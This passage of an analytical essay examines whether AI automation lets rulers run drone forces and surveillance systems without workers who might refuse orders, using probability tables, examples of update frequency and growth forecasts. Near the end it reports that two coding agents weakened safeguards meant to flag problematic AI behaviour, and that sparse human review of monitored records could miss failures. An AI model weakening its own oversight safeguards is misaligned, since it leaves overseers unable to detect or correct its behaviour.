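Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, has tried to measure how well AI does whole jobs. Its tests use its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and require the model to find the relevant background itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65 percent on average in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's staff also cooperated with the tests, so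 a model might do worse for an employer whose staff had just left in anger.

However, AI also makes a walkout less damaging, because an agent can learn a system from the records that staff leave behind. When the contractors left Afghanistan, they took their knowledge of the supply system with them. An agent can read millions of lines of unfamiliar code and years of repair records much faster than a new engineer can. Departing staff would have to destroy those records to take the same knowledge away, and a ruler can keep copies.

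### Three overseers instead of twelve maintainers

Suppose robots eventually learn to repair drones, and the hypothetical drone force replaces its 12 maintainers with AI and three overseers, who approve unusual repairs and step in when the robots fail. Each overseer refuses independently with probability p, as in the original calculation. The result depends on how many overseers the system needs.

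| Arrangement | Refusals that stop repairs | Chance of stopping if p = 0.3 | Chance of stopping if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 maintainers, 8 needed | 5 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| AI and 3 overseers, any 1 enough | 3 | 0.027 | 0.13 |
| AI and 3 overseers, 2 needed | 2 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| AI and 3 overseers, all needed | 1 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Replacing 12 people with three can therefore make repairs ten times less likely to stop or more than twice as likely to stop, depending on how many of the three must approve them. A ruler would want approval from any one overseer to be enough. But an overseer who can approve everything alone can also sabotage the fleet or hand it to a rival. A ruler who fears this may require two approvals, which raises the chance of stoppage from 0.027 to 0.22 and gives up most of the benefit.

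The system might also come to need all three overseers by accident. If one understands the robots, another the diagnostic software and the third the parts supply, each is a chokepoint, and the ruler may not find out until one of them stops work.

With so few posts to fill, the ruler can also vet candidates more carefully. If vetting reduced each overseer's chance of refusing to 5 percent, the chance of a stoppage would be only 14 percent, even if the system needed all three. Three people are also cheaper to pay well and easier to watch than twelve.

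Automation reduces the engineers' leverage only once the employer needs fewer of them, and their leverage can rise again if the employer then dismisses too many. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents. This implies that 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them. The surveillance agency with 100 engineers needed 75 of them, so with agents it might need 45. Stopping it would then take 56 refusals instead of 26, so the 30 engineers who were willing to refuse an order to track protesters would no longer be enough.

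Suppose the agency then cuts its staff to 60 to save money, without regard to their opinions. About 18 of those who remain would refuse, and 16 refusals are enough to stop the agency. A ruler who wants to be safe from refusals has to keep paying engineers who seem unnecessary, or make sure the dissenters leave.

### How often the force needs an update

A refusal to update a system has no effect until the system needs an update. Suppose the system needs an update every u days, the engineers refuse at a random time, and the ruler needs r days to replace them. If r is smaller than u, the chance that the system needs an update before the replacements are ready is r/u. If r is larger, it is certain to need one.

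An army may need to update its weapons very often. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. At a constant percentage rate of decline, the shell's hit rate would have halved about every 12 days. An attack drone that relies on radio or satellite signals could face a similar problem.

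Unarmed civilians also adapt, but a government has more ways to respond because it can outlaw their methods, while an army cannot order its enemy to stop jamming. The US standards institute NIST found in July 2020 that masks raised the error rate of the best face-matching algorithms from about 0.3 percent to about 5 percent. By the end of that year, some developers had cut their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. A government that could not get such an update could instead ban masks, as Hong Kong's government did at protests in October 2019, and arrest people for hiding their faces.

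Suppose a drone army needs an update every 14 days, and a police face-matching system needs one every two years. The chances that an update falls due before the ruler has replaced the engineers are then:

| | Human replacements ready in 30 days | AI ready in 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Drones fighting an adapting army | 100% | 21% |
| Cameras watching unarmed civilians | 4% | 0.4% |

The engineers who update the police system have little leverage even without AI, because the ruler can almost always replace them in time. AI makes far more difference in a war, where engineers would otherwise almost certainly hold up an update the army needed.

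Hackers could force the police to update their software more often. In 2021 Belarusian hackers opposed to President Alexander Lukashenko broke into police and interior ministry databases. AI may make such attacks easier. In the first weeks of a project that searched important software for flaws, the AI model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious ones, and patching them became harder than finding them. Police whose engineers had left might need a patch within days. The hackers' advantage may not last if AI can also write the patch.

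### Dependence on the AI's supplier

A ruler who rents the AI from a foreign company can lose it within minutes. Suppose the company closes the drone force's account. The robots stop making repairs, and the drones become unusable after about three weeks, as they did when the human maintainers walked out. The ruler dismissed those maintainers a year ago, and some have found other jobs. Replacing the AI may take longer than replacing the maintainers would have, and the ruler's police cannot reach the people who closed the account, because they work abroad.

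The ruler can avoid this by running a published model on chips the force already owns. It would be somewhat less capable than the best models, but that may not matter for routine repairs. Cost could be a bigger problem for engineering. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. At that rate, 45 engineers working 250 days would use $27 million worth a year. A state can afford that, but it needs either a supplier willing to sell to it or a large stock of chips.

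### Would the AI refuse?

The model could also refuse, if its developers had trained it to. Its copies' refusals would be less independent than people's, because every copy has the same weights. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model will refuse to repair drones that have fired on a crowd, the chance that 12 copies all refuse is still close to 10 percent. Adding a second model from another company, with its own independent 10 percent chance of refusing, would reduce the chance that both models refuse to 1 percent.

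Repair work also gives a model little reason to refuse, because a worn motor looks the same whether the drone was searching for a lost child or following a journalist. Developers could require the model to check the drone's flight records before repairing it, but the ruler could withhold the records or choose a model without that requirement. A human maintainer at the same base might hear about a massacre from a cousin and so have a reason to refuse.

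AI might also disobey a ruler for reasons nobody intended. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Such failures are one reason to keep human overseers, though they may see very little. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for a closer look and passes only around 50 to a person, 凤凰网 reports. Overseers who examine one flagged record in 2,000 could easily miss a malfunction or an atrocity that they would have refused to support.

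### How soon could this happen?

AI could take over most of the engineering within a few years, according to some forecasts. Anthropic says the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months, and reached 12 hours of human work in early 2026. If that continued, models could do a month's work, about 170 hours, by the middle of 2027. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

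Anthropic expects that organizations of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. It warns that governments could use this productivity for "authoritarian surveillance of whole populations".

There are also reasons to expect slower progress. Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that the trend will flatten because models never learn good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. An Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job and the AI failed every task, but he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

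Trammell's objection applies less to a police force than to an AI company. The company needs a series of discoveries, each building on the last, while the police need many mostly unrelated faults fixed, and agents can easily divide that work among themselves. Governments would also keep the models they already have if AI companies agreed to slow down, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes they will (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

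Physical work will probably take longer to automate. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, a standard that deliberately excludes physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with slower gains in fields that need expensive or slow experiments. Robotic repair may be one of these fields, since a robot that learns on real drones will break some. A ruler could therefore stop needing most programmers while still needing mechanics, so the 12 maintainers might keep their leverage for years after the engineers lose theirs.
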